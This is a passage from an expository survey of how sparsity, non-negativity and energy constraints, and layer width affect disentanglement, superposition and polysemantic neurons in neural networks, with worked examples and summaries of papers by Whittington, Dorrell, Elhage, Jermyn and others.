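Choosing a different prior does not help. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved that for any two or more independent factors whose joint distribution has a density, infinitely many invertible transformations leave the distribution unchanged but make every new coordinate depend on every factor. For example, if two factors are uniform between 0 and 1, one can convert each to a normally distributed value, rotate the pair and convert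 the results back. The new values are again independent and uniform, but each depends on both factors. Since both versions account for the same data, no method that uses only unlabelled data can determine which one is disentangled.

The theorem implies that disentangling is possible only with some assumption about the data or the model. Several assumptions are known to be enough. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, mention one in which the prior depends on an additional observed variable. Another assumption that might be enough is that most factors are absent from most inputs.

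### How a cap breaks the tie

Suppose two independent factors are each non-zero on 10% of inputs, and that their values vary when they are present. An aligned code gives each factor its own neuron, while a rotated code uses the sum and difference from the example above. The active counts are:

| Factors present | Share of inputs | Active neurons, aligned code | Active neurons, rotated code |
|---|---|---|---|
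| Neither | 81% | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly one | 18% | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 1% | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | 0.20 | 0.38 |

When only one factor is present, the aligned code uses one neuron, while the rotated code uses both because that factor contributes to both the sum and the difference. The two codes carry the same information, so a penalty on the average number of active neurons favours the aligned code.

Every other rotation also averages 0.38, except quarter turns, which only swap the neurons or flip their signs. A code one degree out of alignment therefore has the same active count as one 45 degrees out, so training can't use the count alone to determine which way to rotate the code. An L1 penalty can provide that direction because it changes with the angle. When one factor has the value 1 and the other is absent, the penalty is proportional to $\cos\theta+\sin\theta$ for a code rotated by an angle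 $\theta$ of up to 90 degrees. The sum is 1 for the aligned code, 1.02 at one degree and 1.41 at 45 degrees.

If each factor is present with probability $q$, the aligned code averages $2q$ active neurons and the rotated code $4q-2q^2$. The difference, $2q(1-q)$, is 0.18 neurons for $q = 0.1$. It reaches its maximum of half a neuron when each factor is present half the time, and falls to zero when both factors are always present.

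A top-k rule favors the aligned code only if k is small enough. With k = 2, both codes fit within the limit on every input, so neither has an advantage. With k = 1, the aligned code loses an activation on the 1% of inputs that contain both factors, while the rotated code loses one on the 19% that contain at least one factor.

The comparison so far covers only rotations of the aligned code. More complicated codes can be just as sparse and still mix the factors. Suppose that whenever only one factor is present and its value is above 1, the code stores that value in the other factor's neuron. The average active count is still 0.2, and anyone who knows the rule can recover both factors, but each neuron now responds to small values of one factor and large values of the other. The transformations in the impossibility theorem pose the same problem. They leave the distribution of activations unchanged,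 so they don't affect any penalty that depends only on this distribution, such as an L1 penalty. A single layer of weighted sums and ReLUs cannot compute the swapped code, but a deep encoder can approximate it. The argument for a cap therefore requires a simple encoder, or some other reason to consider only linear codes.

### Factors that are always present, or always together

When both factors are present on every input, the aligned and rotated codes both always use two neurons, so the active count no longer favours either. An L1 penalty can even favour the rotated code, which mixes the factors. For two independent factors that are uniform between −1 and 1, the average absolute value of each is 0.5, so the aligned code has an average penalty of 1. Rotating the code by 45 degrees lowers the average to $\tfrac{2\sqrt2}{3}\approx 0.94$. This happens because the pairs of values fill a square,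 points with an equal L1 penalty form a diamond, and the rotation lines up the square's sides with the diamond's.

Whittington and colleagues trained a network on six factors that were always present. They tried a range of strengths for the sparsity penalty, and none separated the factors. The same kind of penalty did separate six categories in an autoencoder when exactly one category was present at a time. Both results fit the tie-breaking argument, which predicts that sparsity helps when most properties are absent from each input and fails when all of them are present, though Whittington and colleagues do not present the experiments as a test of it.

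The argument also fails when the factors occur together. Suppose both are present on the same 10% of inputs and always have equal values. The aligned code averages 0.2 active neurons. In the rotated code, the difference is always zero, so only the neuron for the sum is ever active, and the average is 0.1. The cap therefore favours merging the two factors into one neuron. If the factors occur together but their values vary independently, both codes average 0.2 active neurons, so the cap favours neither.

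Real cases usually lie in between. Let $r$ be the share of inputs with exactly one of the factors, and $t$ the share with both at equal values. The aligned code averages $r+2t$ active neurons and the rotated code $2r+t$, so the rotated code uses fewer when the factors occur together more often than apart. If two properties never vary separately, one neuron for both is a fair description, because nothing in the data marks them as two factors. If they vary separately on even a few inputs, a person would still want to tell them apart, but the cap may lead the network to merge them. Such merging occurs in sparse autoencoders trained on language models.

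### Non-negative activity at low energy

Every drawing has a size and a position, so limiting the number of active neurons does not help to separate these factors. Two other limits on activity can help, both based on the brain, where firing rates cannot be negative and firing uses energy. Whittington and colleagues turn these facts into three constraints on a network: no activation may be negative, the *energy* (the sum of the squared activations) should be low, and the weights should be small. None of these directly limits the number of active neurons.

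Take two independent factors $e_1$ and $e_2$, each with mean zero, variance $\sigma^2$ and values between $-a$ and $a$. A neuron that depends linearly on both has the activation

$$z=m_1e_1+m_2e_2+b,$$

where $b$ is a constant offset. Because the factors are independent, both sometimes take their least favourable values on the same input, and the activation then falls to $b-a(|m_1|+|m_2|)$. To prevent negative values, the offset must be at least $a(|m_1|+|m_2|)$. A larger offset would only add energy. With the smallest possible offset, the average energy is

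$$\mathbb E[z^2]=\sigma^2(m_1^2+m_2^2)+a^2(|m_1|+|m_2|)^2=(\sigma^2+a^2)(m_1^2+m_2^2)+2a^2|m_1||m_2|.$$

Summed over all neurons, the first term on the right depends only on the total variance of the activations, which can't be zero if the layer is to carry any information. For a given total variance, the energy is therefore lowest when the last term is zero for every neuron, so that each neuron depends on at most one factor.

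If the factors are uniform between −1 and 1, then $a=1$ and $\sigma^2=1/3$, and two neurons compare as follows:

| | One factor per neuron | Rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Offset of each neuron | 1 | 1.41 |
| Total energy, no negative activations | 2.67 | 4.67 |
| Total energy, negative activations allowed | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The last row is the original tie, because if activations may be negative, no offset is necessary and a rotation leaves the energy unchanged. As with an L1 penalty, the weights are limited so that the network can't shrink its activations and enlarge the next layer's weights to compensate. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) explains in terms of symmetry that energy costs remove the freedom to rescale the activity, and non-negative firing rates remove the freedom to rotate it.

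This derivation assumes that the network receives the factors directly. Whittington and colleagues also proved a version for networks that receive only linear mixtures of the factors, as long as the mixing directions are at right angles and equally long. That condition holds approximately when a few factors are randomly mixed into many observed values.

### What happens when a constraint is missing

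Whittington and colleagues tested the theory on a linear network with a hidden layer of 188 neurons. The inputs were mixtures of six independent factors, and the network had to output six other mixtures of the same factors. With all the constraints in place, the neurons divided into groups, one for each factor. When the researchers removed any one constraint, the neurons mixed the factors. Results were similar for autoencoders, including deep ones trained on nonlinear mixtures.

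Networks with five hidden layers separated the factors in every layer when the inputs were linear mixtures. When Whittington and colleagues cubed each input value and kept the same targets, the early layers mixed the factors and only the later ones separated them. The theory applies directly to the last hidden layer because the output is a linear function of it. The early layers have to undo the cubing, which they can't do with activations that are linear in the factors.

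To measure the separation, Whittington and colleagues introduced a score they call the mutual information ratio, or MIR. The MIG requires each factor to have only one informative neuron, but their theory does not. One neuron can be replaced with four copies, each with half the activation and half the outgoing weight, without changing the output, the energy or the size of the weights. The MIR therefore asks whether each neuron has one factor, instead of whether each factor has one neuron. For neuron $n$, it divides the information about the neuron's best factor by the sum of its information about all factors:

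$$r_n=\frac{\max_f I(z_n;v_f)}{\sum_f I(z_n;v_f)},\qquad \mathrm{MIR}=\frac{\bar r-1/F}{1-1/F}.$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average of $r_n$ over the neurons that are ever active, and $F$ is the number of factors. A neuron that is equally informative about all factors has $r_n=1/F$, and a layer of such neurons scores 0.

In the earlier example of three neurons that encode size and position, n2 provides 2.6 bits, of which 2.4 are about position, so its ratio is 0.92. The ratios of n1 and n3 are 1 and 0.95, which gives a MIR of 0.91, compared with a MIG of 0.5. If a code has one neuron for each size, each of those neurons has a ratio of 1, although size contributes nothing to the MIG. However, the MIR does not measure whether every factor is represented, so it would still be 1 if every neuron encoded only size. Whittington and colleagues do not propose the MIR as a gold standard.

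They used the MIG for their tests on variational autoencoders, a common type of generative model. On Shapes3D, a set of artificial images with six known factors, their models generally scored higher than β-VAE, a standard method that puts extra weight on matching the prior. Adding a ReLU to β-VAE also raised its MIG. On dSprites, the high-scoring β-VAE models reconstructed the images badly because they had stopped using some of their neurons.

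### A correction for nonlinear codes

The published proof for mixed inputs contained an error, which the corrected version of the paper explains. The theorem holds only if the activations are linear functions of the factors, and a counterexample shows what can happen otherwise. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be uniform between −1 and 1, and let $u=(e_1+e_2)/\sqrt2$ and $v=(e_1-e_2)/\sqrt2$. Four neurons have the activations

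$$\max(u,0),\quad \max(-u,0),\quad \max(v,0),\quad \max(-v,0).$$

One neuron represents the positive values of $u$ and another its negative values, and two more do the same for $v$, so none of the four needs an offset. The average energy of this code is 0.67. The best linear code with equally large output weights has twice that energy, 1.33, even though it separates the factors while the four neurons all mix them.

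Replacing $u$ and $v$ with $e_1$ and $e_2$ gives four neurons that each depend on one factor, and the energy is again 0.67. In both versions, exactly two of the four neurons are active on almost every input. So once neurons can split a factor into positive and negative parts, neither the energy nor the number of active neurons distinguishes the separated code from the mixed one. This is a serious gap in the theory, because ReLU layers can easily produce such codes. For nonlinear codes, Whittington and colleagues now rely on their experiments alone.

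The retina also uses split codes. Some of its cells come in pairs, with an ON cell for values above a baseline and an OFF cell for values below it. *Convex Efficient Coding* finds that this splitting is optimal for a variable that is rarely at its baseline, but not for a sparse one.

### Range matters more than independence

The energy argument uses independence to remove the covariance between the factors from the energy and to ensure that the factors sometimes reach their extreme values together. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues showed in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) that strongly correlated factors can still end up in separate neurons, provided that all combinations of their extreme values occur.

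Three small datasets each have two factors, $s_1$ and $s_2$. The separated code uses $s_1$ and $s_2$, and the mixed code uses $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(s_1-s_2)/\sqrt2$. Both codes add to each value the smallest offset that keeps it from going negative.

| Pairs of values in the data | Energy, separated | Energy, mixed | Active count, separated | Active count, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (±1, ±1), all four equally often | 4 | 6 | 1 | 1.5 |
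| The same four, but with equal signs 80% of the time | 4 | 6 | 1 | 1.5 |
| (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), all four equally often | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

The factors are independent in the first dataset and strongly correlated in the second, yet the energies are identical. In the third dataset the factors are uncorrelated, but they never reach −1 together. The mixed neurons then need an offset of only 0.71, while the separated ones still need 1, so mixing takes less energy.

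In these examples, the number of active neurons rises and falls with the energy because the offsets make each neuron's lowest value zero. If negative activations were allowed and the offsets removed, the third dataset would give the opposite result, with one active neuron in the separated code and two in the mixed one. So whether a cap on active neurons favours separation can depend on which value of a factor the network represents as zero.

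For two factors with their means subtracted, and with signs chosen so that neither extends further below zero than above it, the exact condition for separation is that

$$\big(\min[w_1s_1+w_2s_2]\big)^2+2w_1w_2\,\mathrm{cov}(s_1,s_2)>w_1^2(\min s_1)^2+w_2^2(\min s_2)^2$$

for all weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that are not both zero, where the minima are over the dataset and cov is the covariance. In the third dataset, $w_1=w_2=1$ gives 1 on the left and 2 on the right, so the condition fails. The strength of the weight penalty does not appear in it at all.

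Dorrell and colleagues confirmed the condition in linear autoencoders, where removing a single data point turned a separated code into a mixed one. A measure of statistical dependence between the factors did not predict which datasets would give separated codes.

They then tried nonlinear networks, which their proof does not cover. In one task, the network saw an image with a single bright pixel and had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it had within that region. When all 81 combinations were equally common, the hidden neurons specialised in one factor or the other. Removing combinations at the corners of the 9 by 9 grid made the neurons mix the factors, and removing more of them made the mixing stronger. Removing the diagonal did not have this effect. Correlations that left all the combinations possible caused less mixing than removing the corners,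 even when the statistical dependence was the same. A similar pattern appeared in a nonlinear autoencoder and in an image model from the disentanglement literature.

The theory also offers an explanation for two conflicting results in neuroscience. Grid cells are neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around. In one experiment, rewards distorted this pattern, so the cells encoded both place and reward, while in another the cells still encoded only place. Dorrell and colleagues point out that the first experiment kept the rewards in fixed places, which made some combinations of place and reward impossible. In the second, all combinations could occur, although some were much more common than others. Dorrell and colleagues also trained networks on simulated rooms, varying how many had fixed rewards and how many had random ones. Separate neurons encoded place and reward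 unless every room had fixed rewards.

The proof assumes perfect reconstruction, so even the rarest input matters. In a test with four corner points, one of which had a probability of 1%, the network separated the factors when errors were heavily penalized. When the penalty was lower, it mixed the factors and no longer reconstructed the rare point accurately. With an L1 penalty instead of the squared energy, the proof guarantees only that separating the factors is no worse than mixing them.

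A low disentanglement score can also result from an incomplete list of factors. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron encoded one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would have classified the neurons for the third as mixed, because its position correlated with the other two.

Whether the factors separate also depends on how the data combine them. If two factors affect the observed data in similar directions, the weights can be smaller when the factors' codes also point in similar directions. *Convex Efficient Coding* extends the exact condition to such cases and shows that this overlap in the data can either cause the factors to mix or prevent them from mixing.

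### Theorems that recover factors from sparsity

The worked examples have two factors and two neurons. For larger numbers of factors and neurons, mathematicians ask whether a model is *identifiable*, meaning that perfect training on unlimited data would recover the true factors, except for their order and scale. Several theorems establish identifiability using some form of sparsity, but they differ in what has to be sparse.

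In the approach of Klindt and colleagues, the activations are sparse. The approach has three steps, the last of which measures how interpretable the results are. The first deals with data that depend on the factors nonlinearly. Under certain assumptions, a network trained to classify such data still encodes the factors linearly. To illustrate this, they added a vision network's activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the activations for a picture of both. They report that the effect was statistically significant, though over only ten further examples.

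The second step recovers sparse factors from their linear mixture, even when there are more factors than neurons. Suppose that at most k factors are present on any input and that each has a known direction in a layer of $M$ neurons. If two different sets of factor values produced the same activations, subtracting one set from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2k directions that equals zero. This is impossible if every 2k of the directions are linearly independent, which requires 2k to be at most $M$. A layer of ten neurons could therefore represent 50 factors without ambiguity if at most five are present at once. In practice the directions are unknown, and learning them requires further assumptions about how varied the data are.

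These first two steps are not fully compatible. The first assumes that the factors can be recovered from the neurons, but a linear layer with fewer neurons than factors allows this only if the factors are sparse. The argument therefore applies to objects that are present only some of the time, but not to properties such as size that are always present.

Other theorems assume sparse connections rather than few active neurons. *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding* (Moran, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) considers data in which each observed value depends on only a few factors. For example, a film's ratings depend on the few genres it belongs to. A viewer may still have an opinion about every genre, so all the neurons can be active at once. The paper's main assumption is that every factor has at least two "anchor" features, which are observed values that depend on that factor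 alone. Anchor features are less plausible in pictures. In dSprites, the brightness of a pixel depends on the shape's size, rotation and position together, so no pixel could be an anchor.

*Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) instead uses sparse connections between the latent space and the outputs. Many tasks share one latent space, and each task has its own output weights, most of which are zero. If each task depends on only a few factors, the sparsest weights that solve all the tasks lead to a disentangled latent space. The tasks must also be varied enough that, for any two factors, some task depends on one without the other. The method cannot separate factors that always appear in the same tasks, much as a cap on activations cannot separate factors that always appear in the same inputs with equal values.

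Sparse connections, like sparse activations, do not always separate the factors. When Whittington and colleagues penalized their network's weights to make them sparse, the factors remained mixed. One likely reason is that each of the network's six outputs depended on all six factors, so the true connections were not sparse.

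## When fewer neurons mean more mixing

Most of the arguments for a cap assumed that the layer had a neuron available for every factor. A designer can also get few active neurons by building a narrow layer, but this often mixes factors instead of separating them. If there are 512 factors and an average input contains eight of them, a 512-neuron layer can give each factor its own neuron and will then average eight active neurons. A 64-neuron layer that represents all 512 factors, with at least one neuron for each, must have neurons that respond to an average of eight or more factors each.

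A narrow layer does no harm when the factors are few and always present. A handful of neurons is enough for the dSprites drawings, and variational autoencoders use narrow layers on purpose. A narrow layer becomes a problem when rare factors far outnumber the neurons, as they probably do in language. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of people with a modest public presence. Language models contain information about some of them, although their names presumably make up far less than one in a million tokens.

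### Two factors in one neuron, and five in two

Elhage and colleagues built a small network in which superposition, the storage of more factors than a layer has neurons, is easy to see. Its input is a list of $n$ numbers, one per factor. Each factor is absent, with a value of zero, with probability $S$, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ compresses the list into $m$ hidden neurons, and the same matrix, transposed, expands it again:

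$$h=Wx,\qquad \hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b),\qquad \mathcal L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-\hat x_i)^2.$$

Column $W_i$ is the direction in the latent space that represents factor $i$, and $b$ is a list of biases. The importance $I_i$ sets how much an error in factor $i$ counts.

The smallest case has two equally important factors and one hidden neuron. The network can use the neuron for the first factor and always output the average value for the second. Or it can store both factors with opposite signs, using $W=(1,-1)$, so that the neuron's activation is $x_1-x_2$. If the first factor is 0.8 and the second is absent, the values before the ReLU are 0.8 and −0.8. The ReLU sets the negative value to zero, so the reconstruction is perfect. The shared code fails only when both factors are present. For example, values of 0.8 and 0.6 give an activation of 0.2 and outputs of 0.2 and 0.

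If each factor is present with probability $p=1-S$, the average error is $p/3-p^2/4$ for the dedicated neuron and $p^2/3$ for the shared one:

| Probability that a factor is present | Error, dedicated neuron | Error, shared neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing is worse when both factors are always present, but better once $p$ falls below 4/7. At $p=0.01$, sharing reduces the error about a hundredfold. The ReLU is essential to this advantage, because any linear readout of two sparse factors from one dimension leaves at least half of each factor's variance unexplained, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

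Elhage and colleagues also trained the network on five factors with two hidden neurons. When all the factors were always present, the network stored the two most important in directions at right angles and did not store the other three. As the factors became rarer, the network stored more of them by letting their directions overlap. When the five factors were equally important and each was present on 5% of inputs, their directions formed a regular pentagon. In a slightly larger version, with 20 factors and about five neurons, the overlap began with opposite pairs like the one above and affected the least important factors first.

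Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If only the first factor is present, with a value of 1, the five values before the bias and the ReLU are

$$(1,\ 0.31,\ -0.81,\ -0.81,\ 0.31).$$

The ReLU removes the negative values. A small negative bias can remove the two false readings of 0.31, and the network makes its directions slightly longer to offset the bias's effect on the true value. Inputs with two factors are harder. If the first and third factors are both 1, their directions largely cancel, and the values become (0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5). The highest reading is for the second factor, which is absent. But when each factor is present on 5% of inputs, two or more of the five are present on only 2.3%, so such errors are rare.

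In this model, the data is sparse and the number of hidden neurons is limited, but the number that can be active at once is not. Both hidden neurons are active on almost every input that contains at least one factor. When factors are rare, training favours one neuron per factor if there are plenty of neurons, as the comparison of aligned and rotated codes showed, but it favours factors sharing neurons if there are too few.

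### From overlapping directions to polysemantic neurons

Overlapping directions and polysemantic neurons are related but distinct. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating a code can make every neuron polysemantic while the factors' directions stay at right angles, so a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. Elhage and colleagues' first model can't show how superposition relates to polysemantic neurons, because its hidden layer is linear and any rotation of it works equally well. They added a ReLU to the hidden layer to make the individual neurons matter, and trained the model with ten factors and five neurons. When the factors were common, the neurons were monosemantic. As the factors became rarer, more neurons became polysemantic, and in between, the same network contained both kinds.

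The same happened in a network that had to compute the absolute values of 100 factors with 40 neurons. If factors don't share neurons, each needs two, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 monosemantic neurons can handle at most 20 of the 100 factors. When the factors were common, the network left the rest out and its neurons were easy to interpret, but when they were rare, it used mixed neurons to compute more absolute values less exactly.

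Many of these mixed neurons had a large weight for one factor and small weights for others. Their strongest activations would nearly all come from the main factor, while their weaker ones would come from several. Auto-interpretation scores that rely on a neuron's strongest examples would therefore make these mixed neurons look monosemantic. Elhage and colleagues note that researchers had seen the same pattern in real language models.

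To measure how much room each factor gets, Elhage and colleagues define its dimensionality as

$$D_i=\frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ rescaled to length 1. A factor with a direction to itself has a dimensionality of 1. Each member of an opposite pair has 1/2, each corner of the pentagon has 2/5, and a factor that the network ignores has 0. When the network packs the factors efficiently, the dimensionalities add up to the number of hidden neurons. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes the same trade-off as a fixed budget of capacity, limited by the dimension of the layer, so that more room for one factor means less for the others.

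Making a layer somewhat wider doesn't necessarily reduce mixing. In a model with 400 equally important factors and 30 hidden neurons, Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the number of neurons doubled the number of factors the network stored. The overlap per factor stayed the same because the network used the extra room to store factors it had previously ignored. Extra width should reduce mixing only once the layer has room for most of the factors that matter.

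Penalizing activity does not solve the problem of a narrow layer either. Adding an L1 penalty on the hidden activations removed the superposition in these toy models, but it raised the error because the network dropped the less important factors. Factors that always occur together can also merge when the layer is too narrow, just as they can under a cap on activity. Elhage and colleagues tested three pairs of such factors in two dimensions. When the pairs were very rare, the six directions formed a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. When they were more common, each pair collapsed into a single direction, the average of the two.

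### More neurons than factors

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, varied the number of neurons separately from the number of inputs and factors. Their main task starts with 512 factors, each present on one input in 64, so an average input contains eight. A fixed random matrix $P$ squeezes the list of factors $f$ into 64 numbers, and the network has to recover all 512 values from them:

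$$x=Pf,\qquad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(L_1x+b),\qquad \hat f=L_2h,\qquad \mathcal L=\lVert f-\hat f\rVert^2.$$

The factors already overlap in the input. Jermyn and colleagues tested whether the hidden layer, which had 1,024 neurons in the main experiments, separates them again. For each neuron, they switched on one factor at a time and divided the neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses to all 512 factors. They counted the neuron as monosemantic if the result exceeded 0.999.

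Networks trained with different learning rates (the size of the steps in training) reached the same error but had very different hidden layers. At low rates, the layer contained many neurons that responded to most of the factors. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 factors had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four had nearly monosemantic neurons. The error therefore didn't show which kind of solution training had found. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that no path of equally good solutions connects the two kinds, and that a network therefore can't drift from one to the other once the error has levelled off.

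Monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while the most polysemantic ones had positive biases. A negative bias keeps a neuron silent until its input is strong enough, so the neuron ignores weak signals from other factors that overlap with its own. Based on this observation, Jermyn and colleagues started training with biases near −1, which silenced every neuron, and slowly let the biases decay towards zero until neurons began to activate and learn. They stopped the decay halfway through training. Networks trained this way became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, with comparable errors.

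The best networks trained with an L1 penalty were about as monosemantic as those given a negative start and had a similar error, but the strength of the penalty needed careful tuning. A weak penalty left more neurons polysemantic, and a strong one hurt performance on the task. The negative start is also sensitive to the speed of the decay. On a harder task, computing absolute values, it was not enough without a slower decay or a higher learning rate. The more monosemantic networks had lower errors on that task.

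Even the most monosemantic networks had a small group of polysemantic neurons, about one per input (33 for 32 inputs, 65 for 64, and 130 for 128). Together these neurons computed an almost linear function that raised each output slightly in proportion to the strength of its factor. Polysemantic neurons can therefore have a simple joint function that isn't visible when they are examined one at a time. Jermyn and colleagues could not determine what the neurons did in the most polysemantic networks.

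Changing the width had the clearest effect:

| Neurons in the hidden layer | Error with the negative start, compared with an ordinary start |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | No visible difference |
| 256, 384 and 512 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | Lower |

Networks with the negative start were much more monosemantic, but they had lower error only when the neurons outnumbered the 512 factors. Adding neurons lowered the error up to that width and, beyond it, mainly increased the number of monosemantic neurons. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively interpret polysemantic neurons as a way to compensate for having too few neurons for the task.

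The extra neurons require more computation. With 64 inputs and 512 outputs, every hidden neuron has 576 weights, so going from 512 to 1,024 neurons raises the number of weights from about 295,000 to 590,000. Jermyn and colleagues tried to save computation by deleting random connections, but the error rose so much that ordinary dense layers did better for the same amount of computing.

A wider hidden layer also can't make up for inputs that contain too many factors. The number of monosemantic neurons began to fall once an average input contained more than 16 of the 512 factors, and almost none remained at around 128, twice the number of input dimensions. In Elhage and colleagues' model, by contrast, rarer factors led to more mixing. The two results are compatible because they concern different bottlenecks. In a narrow hidden layer, common factors interfere too much when they share neurons,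 so the network drops most of them and represents each of the rest with its own neuron. In Jermyn and colleagues' task, the bottleneck comes before the hidden layer, and when too many factors overlap in the 64 input dimensions, later neurons can't separate them.

### Mixing by chance

A layer can have enough neurons to give every factor its own and still end up with polysemantic neurons. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues call this "incidental polysemanticity" in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024) and trace it to the random weights at the start of training. One neuron may happen to respond more strongly than any other to both dogs and aeroplanes. Training amplifies the responses that are already strongest, so that neuron can end up representing both.

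Pressure to keep few neurons active contributes to this mixing. An L1 penalty eliminates a factor's smallest weights first, while the reconstruction error makes the larger ones grow, so usually one neuron ends up representing each factor. If the same neuron represents two factors with the same sign, they interfere, and the neuron has to stop representing one of them. If it represents them with opposite signs, a ReLU at the output can distinguish them, as in the opposite pair above, and nothing in training moves them to separate neurons.

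The expected number of such neurons follows from a short calculation. With $n$ factors and $m$ neurons, there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of factors. Each pair has a chance of $1/m$ of starting out strongest on the same neuron, and half of these cases have opposite signs, which gives

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot\frac1m\cdot\frac12\approx\frac{n^2}{4m}.$$

For 256 factors, the formula predicts about 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 neurons and about four in a layer of 4,096. Experiments over this range matched the formula. The layer would need more than 16,000 neurons, 64 times the number of factors, to bring the expected number of polysemantic neurons below one.

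No input in these experiments contained two factors at once, so sharing a neuron caused no errors. If dogs and aeroplanes sometimes appeared together, the shared neuron would cause errors, and training might separate them. Many pairs of unrelated properties rarely occur together, so chance mixing remains plausible in real networks, but its rate could be quite different.

### Do monosemantic neurons hold large networks back?

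In *Learning from Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2024) propose that large networks perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. They started with an experiment on Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. They switched off a neuron that responded to French and measured how much worse the model became at predicting French text. The damage was smaller in larger models. That fits their hypothesis, but larger models may instead have several monosemantic neurons for French, so that losing one matters less.

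To find monosemantic neurons cheaply during training, Wang and colleagues score how far an activation $z$ lies from the neuron's mean $\bar z$, relative to its variance $S^2$:

$$\phi(z)=\frac{(z-\bar z)^2}{S^2}.$$

A neuron that is usually close to its mean and occasionally far from it gets a high score on those occasions. In each batch, their method takes the highest-scoring neuron, replaces its activation with the mean, and reverses the sign of its gradient, so that training weakens the response. They applied this while fine-tuning existing networks:

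| Network and test | Original | With inhibition | With inhibition, tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, language understanding, average score | 79.6 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| Swin, 28 million parameters, ImageNet accuracy | 80.9% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| Swin, 88 million parameters, ImageNet accuracy | 85.1% | 85.1% | 85.2% |
| ConvGRU, rainfall forecasts, mean absolute error (lower is better) | 1003.41 | 1003.25 | 998.81 |

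The gains are small, although Wang and colleagues report that they are statistically significant. With untuned settings, nearly half of BERT's net gain came from one test, on grammatical acceptability. Replacing the activation without reversing the gradient left BERT's average at 79.6, so the reversal seems to matter. But the score measures how unusual an activation is, and a neuron that responded rarely and strongly to both French and tax law would score just as highly. The gains might come from discouraging rare, strong activations of any kind.

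A follow-up by the same group, *Learning Towards Emergence* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2025), tested the score on neurons that an independent method had linked to particular properties. These neurons scored much higher on inputs with their own property than on other inputs, and higher than randomly chosen neurons. The group then sampled 1,000 neurons from each of six Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and looked for the label that each neuron responded to most distinctively. The labels were broad, such as nine European languages or nine programming and markup languages. The responses became less distinctive as the models grew. Broad labels may exaggerate this trend, since a neuron that responds to one Python idiom would be inactive on most Python code and look undistinctive. The group also concedes that its earlier method, which inhibited at most 100 neurons, would have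 a negligible effect on large models, and replaces it with a penalty for use in pretraining.

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, dispute the link between model size and monosemanticity. Using a measure computed from each neuron's input weights and bias, they found no steady trend. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters was more monosemantic than the one with 6.9 billion, but the one with 1 billion was less monosemantic than the one with 1.4 billion. The two largest GPT-2 models were more monosemantic than the medium one, while the still larger GPT-Neo was less so. Yan and colleagues add that such comparisons are unreliable when the models differ in training data and methods.

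They looked instead at how a single model changes during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers. In three GPT-2 models, DPO raised their measure in the earlier layers but lowered it in later ones. For Llama 2, which has no biases, they measured how much activations differed between texts, and this also increased. They then modified DPO to penalise similar activations, and report more varied representations and better alignment with the preferences.

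This is weak evidence about monosemantic neurons. Yan and colleagues measure the difference between two texts by the angle between their activations, and rotating the latent space doesn't change these angles. A code with one factor per neuron can therefore get the same value on this measure as one that thoroughly mixes factors across neurons. Monosemantic neurons may also not have caused the improvement, even though both increased during the same training.

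Neither side has compared networks that differ only in how monosemantic they are. Jermyn and colleagues came close in their toy task, where monosemantic networks did slightly worse when neurons were somewhat scarce and better when they were plentiful. If that carries over to real networks, inhibiting monosemantic neurons could help a network that is short of neurons but not a wider one. Lecomte and colleagues call for measurements of this trade-off in networks trained on real tasks.

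### A low active count needs a wide layer

The layer's width has to match the total number of factors, and the number of active neurons has to match how many factors are present on one input. For 512 independent factors, each present on one input in 64, a disentangled layer needs at least 512 neurons. A top-k rule with k = 8 would match the average input but lose factors on about 40% of inputs, because those inputs contain more than eight. With k = 16, it would lose factors on less than half a percent of inputs, and only 3% of the neurons would be active. In a layer of 64 neurons, k = 16 would let a quarter of the neurons be active, and an active neuron could still represent any of eight or more factors.

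How much computation a wider layer needs depends on how the hardware and software treat inactive neurons. An ordinary layer computes every pre-activation, including those that the cap then discards, so a layer eight times as wide needs about eight times as much computation. Elhage and colleagues consider an ideal network that spends computation only on active neurons. Splitting a polysemantic neuron into one neuron per factor would then require no extra computation, and superposition would probably no longer be the best strategy. Mixture-of-experts models partly achieve this by dividing a layer into blocks of neurons and running only a few blocks on each input, which saves computation as long as neurons that are needed together are in the same block.

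## Limiting the latent variables of generative models

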